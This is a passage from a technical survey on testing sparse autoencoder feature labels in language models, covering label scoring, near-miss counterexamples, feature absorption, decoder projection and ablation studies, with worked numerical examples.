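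The same label can score very differently under different methods. In the study by Paulo and colleagues, one feature's label began "Verbs that link a subject to additional information". It scored 0.9 on fuzzing, because the judge could match a marked "is" to the description. It scored 0.43 on detection, worse than guessing, because such verbs occur in most English passages. Another feature, labelled as firing on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but 0.19 on simulation, where the judge had to predict which parts of the address would activate the feature.

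Across 800 labels, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Human ratings of 81 labels agreed best with fuzzing (0.69), followed by simulation (0.60) and detection (0.59). Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 features with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge would cost about $600 to $700 by detection or fuzzing, and $18,700 by simulating one token at a time.

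These scores can show which of two labels is better. For one feature, a label written from the top passages described a buffer, in the sense of something that separates or protects, and scored 0.74 on detection. A label written from passages across the whole activation range added words such as "buff" and "Buffy" and scored 0.93. For another feature, the label from the top passages scored higher. It was about food and scored 0.89, while the whole-range label was a vague remark about prepositions and articles and scored 0.54. Neither way of choosing passages is always better, so scoring both labels is worthwhile.

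Yes-or-no judgements do not test claims about how strongly a feature fires. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) constructed 80 synthetic features with known correct labels. It paired each correct label with a false one that named the same trigger but swapped the cases of strong and moderate activation. The yes-or-no and fuzzing-style methods ranked the correct label strictly higher for at most 22 features. A method based on coarse activation levels did so for 67, and the paper's own method did so for all 80.

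### Writing new examples from the label

A researcher can ask a language model to write passages that fit the label instead of searching a corpus for them. Checking whether the feature fires on these passages measures recall directly and identifies labels that omit a condition for the feature to fire.

*SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples of labels that failed when tested on new texts. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to web development instructions, but texts written from that description did not activate it at all. Texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. A second feature was labeled "third-person singular verbs", but texts written from that label did not activate it either. It actually responded to the word "Hates" in film titles. Both labels sound plausible, and a quick look at the top passages would probably not have shown that they were wrong.

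EleutherAI had a model write sentences to match 300 labels, and for a significant fraction of the labels, the sentences did not activate the feature. The label could be wrong, or the model could have written poor sentences. Sentences that do activate the feature don't confirm the label either, because the model may cover only some of the cases the label describes. For example, if a feature labeled "stop" activates only on "don't stop", the model might write "don't stop" every time, and the label would pass even though it is too broad. A label that is too narrow will also pass, because the test includes no sentences outside the label.

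### Near misses

A near miss shares surface traits with the text that activates a feature but lacks the concept in the label. Random passages are rarely near misses. Paulo and colleagues note that a random passage is unlikely even to contain the word that a feature responds to.

A label can score well against random passages even when the feature has very low recall. If a judge using the label accepts 90% of activating passages and 5% of the rest, the judge will be right 92.5% of the time on a test with equal numbers of each. But if the feature fires on one passage in a thousand, the judge will accept 900 activating passages and 49,950 others out of a million. The feature therefore fires on fewer than 2% of the passages that seem to fit its label.

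Passages that activate other features with similar decoder vectors are one source of harder test cases. Paulo and colleagues cite earlier work in which many labels could not distinguish a feature from its close neighbours. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, select non-activating sentences that are similar to the activating ones. They report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing labelling methods. In their view, automatic methods tend to produce labels that are too broad and fail to account for features that respond to several unrelated patterns. They therefore write each label as a set of components and refine it repeatedly in a tree-based search, which they say improves its quality.

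*SAGE* (2025) also revises labels in rounds, using a language-model agent that proposes several explanations and tests them against the feature's activations. Revision should produce better labels, but the passages used to revise a label can't independently test it, so the final version needs to be tested on new passages.

The most extensive near-miss study, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026), tests features that supposedly represent reasoning. Researchers usually find these features by comparing activations on worked-out solutions with activations on ordinary text, but the solutions also contain many characteristic words, such as "wait" and "therefore". For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, the study took the 100 features that differed most in activation between the two kinds of text, then inserted a few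 of each feature's most activating tokens into ordinary web text.

Between 45% and 90% of the features became more active. These figures include effects as small as a fifth of a standard deviation, and they use each feature's strongest response across several ways of inserting the tokens. At layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, on mathematics problems, 45 features responded, but only 23 showed a large effect. At layer 27 of Gemma-3-4B, 89 responded, and 66 showed a large effect.

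Ma and colleagues then examined 248 of the features that had not responded. For each feature, Gemini 3 Pro proposed a pattern that the feature might detect, wrote non-reasoning text containing it, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that most activated the feature to remove it. Non-reasoning text counted as a false positive if it activated the feature above half of its maximum on the original passages, and a paraphrase counted as a false negative if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. All 248 features had counterexamples of both kinds. Many responded to openings such as "Let's break down", whether or not any reasoning followed.

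This refutes the claim that any of these features fires on reasoning and nothing else. It doesn't measure how often the label would fail on ordinary text, since the model had up to ten rounds to look for failures. The researchers acknowledge that it also doesn't rule out features that mix verbal cues with aspects of reasoning, or reasoning represented across many features at once.

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect such features. Suppose every reasoning passage contains the same cue with strength 1, while everything else that makes it reasoning varies from passage to passage. This variable part also has a total strength of about 1, spread over 100 perpendicular directions with about 0.1 in each. A sparsity penalty that shrinks every component by 0.3, and sets anything smaller than that to zero, leaves the cue with 0.7 and removes almost all the rest. Their bound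 implies that, on average, less than 0.3% of the variable part's squared strength remains. The model is deliberately simple and does not describe how an SAE trains, but it shows how an SAE could keep a cue such as "wait" while discarding almost everything else that makes a passage reasoning.

### Features that miss text like their own examples

When a text written from a feature's label doesn't activate the feature, the label may be inaccurate, or the feature may miss some of the text it should respond to. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested features without using labels. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini ten top-activating passages and five others sampled with a preference for stronger activations, then asked for ten similar texts. The feature's sensitivity is the share of these new texts that activate it. In early trials, adding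 an automatic label to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. The researchers suspected that some labels were too general.

The main analysis covered 2,061 features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Most had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard interpretability test, 82 fired on at most five of their ten new texts, and 23 of those fired on at most two. A feature can therefore have a clear theme and a good label score but still miss most texts that share the theme. With only ten texts per feature, some of the 82 may have scored low by chance, since a feature with a true sensitivity of 70% has a 15% chance of firing on five or fewer. Chance is a poor explanation for the 23, because the same feature would fire on two or fewer only about once in 600 tries.

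To check whether the new texts were just bad imitations, human annotators compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with that feature's real examples. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages, and judged only one unrelated.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 in those with a million. Tian and colleagues excluded from these averages any feature with fewer than 15 activating passages in two million tokens, and any that often stopped activating when they shortened its own examples. This removed 79% of features in the largest SAEs, so the results apply to common features that don't need much context.

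### Feature absorption

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied one well-understood cause of such gaps, using features for the first letter of a word, where the right answer is always known. It compared these features with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the first letter directly from the model's internal state, and found that no SAE feature performed as well as the probes.

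In a layer 3 SAE for Gemma-2-2B, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short", although the model can spell the word and a probe for "starts with S" classifies it correctly. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Its decoder vector points slightly towards the probe's direction, with a cosine of 0.12. That is about a fifth of feature 6510's cosine, but feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the model's state.

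Removing feature 1085 disrupted the model's choice of first letter for "short" far more than removing any other feature. The effect disappeared when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of the feature along the probe's direction. For this word, the specific feature had absorbed the general feature's function.

The sparsity penalty rewards this arrangement. Let f1 be the direction for "starts with S" and f2 the direction for "short", perpendicular and of length 1. The model's state is f1 + f2 on "short" and f1 on other S words. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1 on "short". It can also let the "short" feature write f1 + f2 and train the S feature to stay off whenever f2 is present. The reconstruction is still perfect, but "short" now needs only one activation. If p is the probability of "short", q that of other S words, and δ the degree of absorption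 from 0 to 1, the average total activation is

p(2 − δ) + q

With p = 0.05 and q = 0.20, the penalty falls from 0.30 without absorption to 0.25 with full absorption. If the SAE fixes every decoder vector at length 1, the penalty falls only to 0.27, because the "short" feature must then fire at about 1.41. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises, so training can move towards absorption in small steps. When Chanin and colleagues trained a four-feature SAE on artificial data with these probabilities, it learned the absorption solution. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four correctly.

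Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Wider and sparser SAEs also had lower sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' tests. Absorption probably accounts for some of these gaps in sensitivity, although Tian and colleagues did not trace individual failures to it. Chanin and colleagues' metric is conservative because it counts only cases where the main feature does not activate at all and a single other feature clearly dominates. Its main limitation is that it covers only spelling. Abstract concepts such as deception have no word list that could be used to check every plain instance.

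Absorption makes it risky to treat an inactive feature as evidence that its concept is absent. The model still has the information that "short" begins with S, but a monitor that tracked only feature 6510 would miss it. Absorption also makes the false negatives in the reasoning study harder to interpret, because a paraphrase that deactivates one feature may activate a more specific one. It does not explain the false positives, where features fired on text that contained no reasoning.

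A label that passes tests on fresh passages, newly written texts and near misses accurately describes when the feature fires, at least for the kinds of text tested. These tests don't show the feature's effect on the model, because their scores depend only on the encoder. If a random vector replaced the feature's decoder vector, the feature would still fire on the same tokens at the same strength, so the scores would not change. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that SAEs whose directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones.

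## Reading a feature's effect from its decoder vector

Decoder projection starts from a feature's other half, the decoder vector. Its formula is

scores = W_U · Norm(d_i)

where Norm is the normalisation that the model applies just before its output matrix W_U. The result is one score for every token in the vocabulary, positive for tokens that the feature promotes and negative for those it suppresses. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, give the example of a feature with "Food" and "food" near the top of its list, which a reader would label "food".

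The method is older than SAEs. In 2020 a pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens, which applies a model's output matrix to its whole state partway through the layers to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. Other researchers later applied the same matrix to individual weight vectors in MLP layers. *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens* (Joseph Bloom and Johnny Lin, 2024) studied features in GPT-2 Small, looking at the distribution of scores over the whole vocabulary as well as the highest-scoring tokens. A typical distribution was roughly bell-shaped, with a few related tokens scoring far above the rest. Some features promoted a whole class of tokens, such as verbs ending in "-ing", and others split the vocabulary by whether a token begins with a space or a capital letter. For one feature, the top ten tokens suggested the label "two capital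 letters after a space", but the full distribution showed that it promoted all-capitals tokens in general.

### The direct path

Suppose the SAE reads the state x_ℓ after layer ℓ of a model with L layers. Because the residual stream is a sum, the final state is

x_L = x_ℓ + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), with k running from ℓ + 1 to L

and the logits are y = W_U · Norm(x_L). Raising the feature's activation by Δ adds Δ d_i to x_ℓ. If the outputs of the later layers don't change, the final state also rises by exactly Δ d_i. In its simplest form, Norm divides the state by its size s. If s doesn't change either, the logits change by

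y′ − y = (Δ / s) · W_U d_i

Norm(d_i) divides by the size of d_i instead of s. Either divisor is the same for every token, so the order of the tokens doesn't change, but the scores don't give the size of the effect in a real run. Gemma-2-2B also compresses large logits at the end, so *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) uses the projection only to describe the shape of a feature's effect and doesn't compare its scale between model families.

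For example, suppose a feature's decoder vector is (0.8, 0.6), which has length 1, and the vocabulary has three tokens. Each token's score is the dot product of the decoder vector and the token's direction in W_U. The direction for "bridge" is (2, 1), so its score is 2 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 2.2.

| Token | Direction in W_U | Score from the direct path | Score after a later block responds |
|---|---|---|---|
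| "bridge" | (2, 1) | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| "fog" | (0, 2) | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| "soup" | (1, −2) | −0.4 | −2.8 |

If s is 10 and the feature fires at 5, the direct path adds 1.1 to the logit of "bridge" and subtracts 0.2 from the logit of "soup". This multiplies the odds of "bridge" over "soup" by e^1.3, or about 3.7. At an activation of 10, the factor is e^2.6, or about 13.5. Doubling the activation squares the factor on this path, which somewhat supports the view that strong activations matter most, at least in the last layers.

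### Later layers

The derivation assumed that later layers ignore the feature, but they take the altered state as input and usually respond to it. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, write the full effect of a small change, leaving out normalisation, as

y′ − y ≈ Δ · W_U (I + J_K) … (I + J_2)(I + J_1) d_i

with one factor for each of the K attention and MLP blocks that follow. I is the identity matrix, which passes the vector on unchanged, and J_k describes how the output of block k changes when its input changes slightly. Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for each route from the feature to the output. Ten later layers contain 20 blocks and therefore about a million routes, and decoder projection keeps only the one that bypasses every block.

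The number of routes doesn't measure how much each one contributes to the effect, but even a single block can change the order of the list. Suppose one later block responds to the 0.8 in the first coordinate by subtracting 0.8 there and adding 0.8 to the second. The feature's total contribution becomes (0, 1.4), which gives the scores in the last column of the table. "Fog" now ranks first, although the decoder vector has not changed.

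Lee and colleagues measured how much this matters in trained models. They clamped features while the model read 100 neutral openings, such as "Findings show that", and found the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's ranking. They then counted how many of these tokens were also in the decoder projection's top 25, and how many were in the top 25 from their own method, which includes the later blocks. For Gemma-3-1B, which has 26 layers, they tested 100 features at each of four layers.

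| Layer of the SAE | Overlap with decoder projection | Overlap when later blocks are included |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
| 13 | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| 17 | 15.4% | 16.1% |
| 22 | 18.3% | 15.6% |

At layer 7, the projection is almost useless for predicting which tokens steering promotes. By layer 22, it does better than the more elaborate method but still misses most of the tokens. The measure probably exaggerates the mismatch, because a token that already ranks near the top has little room to rise. Even so, a coherent token list from an early layer is usually a poor prediction of the feature's effect.

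An incoherent list of tokens is equally weak evidence that a feature does nothing. For one GPT-2 Small feature, the top projected tokens included fragments such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while Lee and colleagues' method gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "forests".

The J matrices also depend on the text the model is processing, and a fixed list of tokens can't describe an effect that changes with the context. In Lee and colleagues' calculations, variation between contexts made up 89% of the effect's average squared size at layer 7 and 20% at layer 22. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. Few features shifted the logits in a consistent direction, although many had a clear description of when they fire.

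### Normalisation in context

The derivation also assumed that the divisor s stays fixed, but s is the size of the state, which changes when the feature is added. In the two-dimensional example, let the final state without the feature be (10, 0), so that s is 10. A feature firing at 5 adds (4, 3), which makes the state (14, 3) and s about 14.3. With the new divisor, the logit of "bridge" goes from 2.00 to 2.17 and that of "fog" from 0 to 0.42. "Fog" gains more, although "bridge" has the higher projected score, because the state already pointed towards "bridge" and the larger divisor cancels most of the gain in its logit.

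The example is extreme because the decoder vector points largely the same way as the state. With thousands of dimensions, the overlap should usually be smaller. Liu and Deng acknowledge that normalising a decoder vector by itself is an approximation. They calculated attention scores with and without this normalisation, and the features ranked in nearly the same order, with average rank correlations of about 0.88 to 0.98 across the layers they sampled. This suggests that the choice between the two approximations has little effect on the ranking, but neither uses the normalisation from a real run, where the divisor depends on everything else in the state.

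### Features that act through attention

The direct path affects only the prediction at the feature's own position. A feature that fires on "Golden" and affects a word ten tokens later must do so through attention, which the projection leaves out.

An attention head compares a query vector from one position with key vectors from that position and earlier ones, and copies more information from positions where the two match well. A feature can change the query or the key without promoting any recognisable token. To find such features, Liu and Deng multiplied decoder vectors by the query and key weights of the next layer and simulated how much attention each feature, as a query, would give to every other feature. They called a feature a query specialist if, in at least one head, its ten strongest matches received over 95% of its attention. Averaged over layers, 54% of features in Gemma-2-9B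 and 10% in Llama-3.1-8B met this criterion.

In 93% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer, removing a query specialist changed the predicted head's attention pattern more than removing a control feature did. Someone with only the token list could easily dismiss such a feature as noise. A feature with a coherent list can also have a second role in attention, because the two groups overlap.

### How many features have a readable token list

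Liu and Deng projected both the encoder and decoder vectors of each feature. The decoder–unembedding projection is the one derived above. The encoder–embedding projection multiplies the encoder vector by the model's embedding matrix, which holds the starting vector of every input token, to identify the tokens that should make the feature fire.

A feature's decoder list counted as readable, or "semantic", if it passed three thresholds. The top ten tokens had to resemble one another in spelling, their embeddings had to point in similar directions, and a few tokens had to dominate the scores of the top hundred. Averaged over layers, 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B had readable lists. One list from Gemma-2-9B contained "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled".

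These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Liu and Deng set each one at the median for a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, so at most half the features in that layer could pass. Raising the thresholds from the 25th to the 75th percentile lowers the average for Gemma-2-9B from 50% to 10%. The pattern across layers is more robust, and its rank correlation with the original pattern stayed above 0.95 throughout that range.

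As a check, Llama-3-70B classified each list by whether its top five tokens shared a meaning, and its classifications agreed well with the thresholds (a kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But the check included only features that had passed all three thresholds or failed all three. It left out mixed cases, such as a list of "red", "blue" and "green", which is coherent but could fail on spelling alone.

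In both Gemma models, readable decoder lists were common in early layers, rarer in the middle and common again near the end. In Llama-3.1-8B, they were almost absent from the early layers, and their share rose to over 50% at the last layer. Llama had many readable encoder lists at the start but almost none after the first third of the model.

Liu and Deng attribute the difference to weight tying. Gemma uses the same vectors to embed input tokens and to score output tokens, while Llama has a separate set for each. In an early layer, the state still contains much of the current token's embedding, which the SAE has to reconstruct. A feature that fires on "bank" therefore tends to have a decoder vector that resembles the embedding of "bank". In Gemma this embedding is also the output direction for "bank", so "bank" appears at the top of the projection even if the feature only indicates that the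 current token is "bank". The early half of Gemma's pattern is therefore weak evidence that features in those layers predict output.

### The ablation check

Liu and Deng also tested whether features with readable lists affect the tokens on those lists. They sampled 100 such features at each of eight layers in Gemma-2-9B and eight in Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature, they took the passage that activated it most and cut the passage off at the token where the activation peaked. They then set the activation to zero and measured the change in the logit of the feature's top projected token. For comparison, they removed a control feature that fired at the same position and had a decoder vector of nearly the same length, but whose list had failed all three thresholds. They found a suitable control for 51 to 99 of the 100 features at each layer.

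Removing the feature with the readable list changed the logit more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer. The median change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the controls. Even the smallest median, 0.8, alters a token's odds by a factor of 2.2.

However, the comparison favours the features under test. Removing a feature subtracts z_i d_i, whose length depends on the activation as well as the decoder vector. Liu and Deng matched the length of the decoder vector but don't report matching the activation, and they chose each passage because the tested feature peaked there. If that feature fired at 50 and the control at 2, the subtracted vector would be 25 times as long for the tested feature, whatever the two token lists contained. There was also no reason to expect the control to affect the measured token, since that token came from the tested feature's list. A stricter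 test would measure whether removing a feature affects its own top token more than it affects other tokens.

The reported medians are also absolute changes, so they don't show whether removing the feature lowered the logit, as the projection predicts, or raised it. The check does support the narrower conclusion that, where these features fire most strongly, they have a sizeable effect on the token the projection picks out. It doesn't measure their effect at ordinary activations.

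### Independence from activating text

Projecting a feature's decoder vector onto the vocabulary uses the model's weights to calculate the feature's direct causal effect on the output logits. It leaves out effects that pass through later layers. Zhang and colleagues class this projection as correlational evidence, but the formula contains no correlations. They are right that a high score doesn't show that the model needs the feature.

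Decoder projection doesn't use activating passages, so it can test a label that was based on them. If someone labels a feature "suspension bridges" after reading its top passages, but the projected tokens are unrelated to bridges, that is evidence against the label as a description of what the feature does, but not of when it fires. The test is circular if the labeller has already seen the tokens. Neuronpedia displays them beside the passages, and some automated methods use them to write descriptions.

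A token list that fits a feature's label may also fit a rival label, such as "suspension bridges" instead of "Golden Gate Bridge", and lists of top passages have the same limitation. Single tokens can also be ambiguous. *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) examines the prompt "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", for which the logit lens scores "bug" far above "insect". The prompt makes clear that "bug" means a software defect, but a decoder projection has no prompt. *Sparse Readout Prism* addresses this ambiguity by training an SAE on the output matrix and splitting the score of "bug" into components, the largest of which concern software defects.

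The decoder vector also depends partly on the activating text. Training fits the encoder and decoder together on a corpus, and the decoder has to reconstruct the states in which the feature fires. In early layers of a model with tied weights, as in the "bank" example, this alone can make the projected tokens match the activating ones. Every decoder vector can also be projected, including one that matches a concept but belongs to a feature that never fires.

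Methods that account for later layers lose some of this independence. *Sparse Readout Prism* points out that lenses that learn a correction for those layers have to fit it on a corpus, and the choice of corpus can affect which tokens they list. Lee and colleagues also need sample text to calculate their J matrices, but the choice of text had little effect on their token lists. Across three random samples from the same collection, on average 89% of all the tokens listed for a GPT-2 Small feature appeared in all three lists.

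### Why steering in the last layers adds little

Researchers sometimes report that a feature's projected tokens fit its label and that steering with the feature makes the model produce those tokens. In the last layers, these are largely the same measurement, which follows from the clamping formula.

Suppose the SAE reads the state after the final layer. Clamping the feature from z_i to c gives x′ = x + (c − z_i) d_i, and only normalisation and the output matrix remain. With the divisor s held fixed,

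y′ − y = ((c − z_i) / s) · W_U d_i

The right-hand side is the decoder projection multiplied by a number that is positive whenever c is above z_i, so steering must then raise the tokens in the order the projection lists them. This holds for any decoder vector, even a random one. Once the list is known, the steering result is almost certain whichever label is correct, so the likelihood ratio between any two labels is about 1.

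If one more block follows, it adds W_U J d_i to W_U d_i. For a token with output direction u, the size of this extra term is at most the length of u times the length of J d_i. If J d_i is a tenth as long as d_i in the worked example, the score of "bridge" can move by at most 0.22 and that of "fog" by at most 0.20, which isn't enough to close the gap of 1.0 between them. The overlap between projection and steering therefore weakens gradually as more layers follow the SAE. It also weakens when the experimenter clamps the feature so high that s changes a lot or the later blocks stop responding in proportion.

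Ablation sets c = 0, so the same argument applies to the check by Liu and Deng. At layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B, only one layer remains, so the arithmetic nearly guarantees an effect on the top projected token. Their result at layer 5 of Gemma-2-9B is more informative because over thirty layers follow, any of which could have cancelled the effect. The median change there was still 1.36, compared with 0.04 for the controls.

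*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the ordinary logit lens strongly predicts where steering works. The derivation also suggests a partial explanation for this. Near the output, adding a vector that lines up with a token's output direction raises that token's logit almost by definition.

Judging steering by longer generated text does not fully remove its overlap with projection. If a late-layer feature directly promotes "bridge", steering makes the model more likely to write the word, and once the word is in the text, the model tends to keep writing about bridges. A judge could then rate the text as being about bridges even if the feature only promoted one token. A disagreement between projection and steering is more informative. If "bridge" tops the projection list but steering mainly produces "fog", normalisation or the later layers must have changed the feature's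 effect.

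## Ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary

Unlike decoder projection, ablation captures what later layers do with a feature, because those layers run on the altered state. The result therefore depends on the rest of the model as well as on the feature, which makes ablation more realistic than projection but harder to interpret.

### The operation and its settings

Zero ablation is the clamping formula with c = 0. At every token position t in a chosen set, the state becomes

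x′_t = x_t − z_i,t d_i

where z_i,t is the activation of feature i at that position. Where the feature is off, nothing changes. The SAE error term stays inside x_t. If the experimenter instead passes on the reconstruction without the feature, x̂ − z_i d_i, the later layers receive x − e − z_i d_i, and the measured effect mixes the loss of the feature with the loss of the error term. With a third of the variance in e, the error term could account for most of the effect.

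When Hoang and Chatterjee ablate a single feature, they compare the reconstruction with the feature to the reconstruction without it, so both runs omit the error term. The runs differ only by that feature, but in both, the later layers receive activations that the model wouldn't have produced by itself.

The replacement value used in an ablation can change the conclusion as well as the size of the effect. Suppose a feature's activation z is 6 when the subject of a sentence is plural and 0 when it is singular, and later layers set the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is" to z − 3. With equal numbers of plural and singular prompts, the feature's average activation is 3.

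| Intervention | "are" minus "is", plural subject | "are" minus "is", singular subject |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | −3 |
| Replace with zero | −3 | −3 |
| Replace with the average, 3 | 0 | 0 |

Under zero ablation, the model gets every plural prompt wrong and every singular prompt right, so the feature looks necessary only for plurals. Under mean ablation, the model has no preference on either kind of prompt, so the feature looks necessary for both. Both results are correct, and they differ because the feature carries information on singular prompts by being off, which only mean ablation removes.

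If a feature fires steadily throughout a task, zero ablation can have a large effect while mean ablation has almost none, unless the mean is taken over general text, where the feature is usually off. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used mean ablation to study grammar, with averages calculated separately for each position over the task's own prompts, and zero ablation to study a classifier.

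The choice of token positions to ablate matters because attention can copy a feature's information from any earlier token where the feature fired. Ablating the feature only at the last token leaves those copies intact. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar effect in an image classifier. Suppressing a feature only at the location where it was most active had almost no effect on the output. Suppressing it across the whole image changed the output more, but never enough to change the predicted class.

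The metric determines which effects of ablation are visible. If the correct token's logit is 2 above its nearest rival's and ablation lowers only that logit by 0.5, the token still ranks first, so accuracy doesn't change. If ablation lowers every logit by 0.5, the token's probability stays the same even though its logit falls.

Removing almost anything disturbs a model a little, so experimenters also ablate control features. A good control is active at the same positions and contributes a vector of similar length, but even a large vector may do very little. In an example from *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026), Gemma-2-9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". They ranked features by how closely their activations were associated with the answer. Removing the top-ranked feature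 barely changed the probability. Removing the 23rd raised it to 0.403, although the subtracted vector was only a quarter as long. They picked this example afterwards to illustrate the contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. But it shows that ablation can make an outcome more likely, in which case the feature was suppressing that outcome.

### Single-token features in 208 layers

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied zero ablation to features with unusually simple labels. They catalogued 3.9 million features from six models and looked for single-token features, which respond to one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "triangle", "triangles" and "triangular". They then ablated at most a few hundred features per layer.

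They used the SAE's weights to choose features for ablation. A feature qualified if its decoder vector had a cosine similarity above 0.2 with the input embedding of one token, the target, and matched that token much better than any other. They ran 4,096 passages of web text through each model, subtracted the feature's contribution wherever it fired, and averaged the change in the target token's logit. For comparison, they ablated random features from the same SAE that were not single-token features and whose typical activation was within a factor of two of the original feature's.

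For each layer, a statistical test asked whether the single-token features lowered the target's logit more than the controls did, with a correction for running 208 such tests. The drop was significant in 178 of the 208 layers. The table breaks this down by model and SAE family. (BatchTopK is a form of TopK that limits the number of active features across a batch of tokens, so the number can vary from token to token.)

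| Model and SAE family | Layers with a significant drop | Median change in the target's logit | Features that leave the target within twice its earlier rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, Gemma Scope | 26 of 26 | −0.0024 | 71% |
| Gemma-2-2B, BatchTopK | 24 of 25 | −0.0050 | 68% |
| Gemma-2-9B, Gemma Scope | 42 of 42 | −0.0055 | 62% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Gemma Scope | 9 of 26 | −0.0030 | 91% |
| Gemma-3-1B, BatchTopK | 18 of 25 | −0.0270 | 68% |
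| Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Scope | 31 of 32 | −0.3744 | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B, Llama Scope | 28 of 32 | −0.0031 | 96% |

In the Gemma models, ablations in late layers had larger effects. With Gemma Scope SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the average change was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. With BatchTopK SAEs on the same model, the corresponding averages were −0.006 and −0.182. However, ablations in early layers disturbed the logit-lens readings of subsequent layers 4 to 16 times as much in total as ablations in late layers did, partly because early layers have more layers after them.

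The larger effects in late layers are partly due to how Cho and colleagues selected features. They chose features whose decoder vectors point towards a token's input embedding. In Gemma, which has tied weights, that is also the token's output direction, so removing such a feature near the last layer has to lower the token's logit. In Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights are not tied, the average drop was largest at layer 1, at 1.83, and was only 0.11 by layer 30.

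Cho and colleagues measured the control features at the positions where the single-token feature fired, but they don't report requiring the controls to be active there. A sparse feature picked at random is off at most positions, and removing it where it is off has no effect. This may be why the controls' median effect was close to zero in every configuration.

A stricter comparison used controls whose decoder vectors also pointed towards the target token, as far as such features existed. Ablating the single-token features still lowered the token's logit significantly more than ablating these controls in eight of the nine layers tested. But at layer 1 of Llama-3.1-8B, the average drop was 1.91 for single-token features and 1.32 for the controls. Much of the effect there may therefore come from the direction of a feature's decoder vector, whether or not the feature responds to only one token.

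### A lower logit and a failed outcome

A statistically significant drop shows that the feature contributes to the readout, but the contribution may be very small, because a test on many features can detect a tiny shift if it is consistent. On Gemma-2-2B with Gemma Scope, the drop was significant in all 26 layers, yet if other logits stay the same, the median change of −0.0024 lowers a token's odds by only about a quarter of one percent. Under the same assumption, the Llama-3.1-8B median of −0.3744 lowers them by 31%, which is substantial but leaves most of the token's odds.

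The effect of ablation also varies widely between kinds of token, which the averages don't show. Cho and colleagues called a token damaged if its logit moved by more than 0.1. By this standard, ablation damaged the token for 58% of number features, 38% of features for function words such as "of", and 13% of features for ordinary nouns.

A feature is strictly necessary for a behaviour only if the behaviour fails without it, and a change in one token's logit does not show that a behaviour failed. The logit at a given position scores the next token, so for a feature that fires on "Manhattan", the experiment measures the model's score for a second "Manhattan" immediately after the first. The model would rarely write that even with the feature intact. A test of behavioural necessity would ablate the feature on prompts that the model completes correctly with "Manhattan" and count how often it stops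 doing so.

The last column of the table comes closer to testing for failure. For 96% to 98% of Llama Scope features, removal left the target token within twice its earlier rank, so a token ranked 40th stayed in the top 80. Cho and colleagues attribute this "recovery" to compensation by other features. But they read the rank with the logit lens at the same layer where they removed the feature, before any later layer had run, so no part of the model could have compensated yet. The result suggests instead that the rest of the state at that layer already supported the token about as well.

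Llama-3.1-8B has both the highest share of barely changed ranks and by far the largest median drop in the final logit. Its single-token features would therefore seem redundant if we looked only at rank, but the most important in the study if we looked only at the final logit.

### Why removing a feature may change little

The label "Golden Gate Bridge" may be right for a feature even if ablating the feature doesn't change the model's output. If the label only describes when the feature fires, it doesn't imply anything about what happens when the feature is removed. Even a label that describes the feature's role in producing an answer can still be right, because the same information may reach the output by another route.

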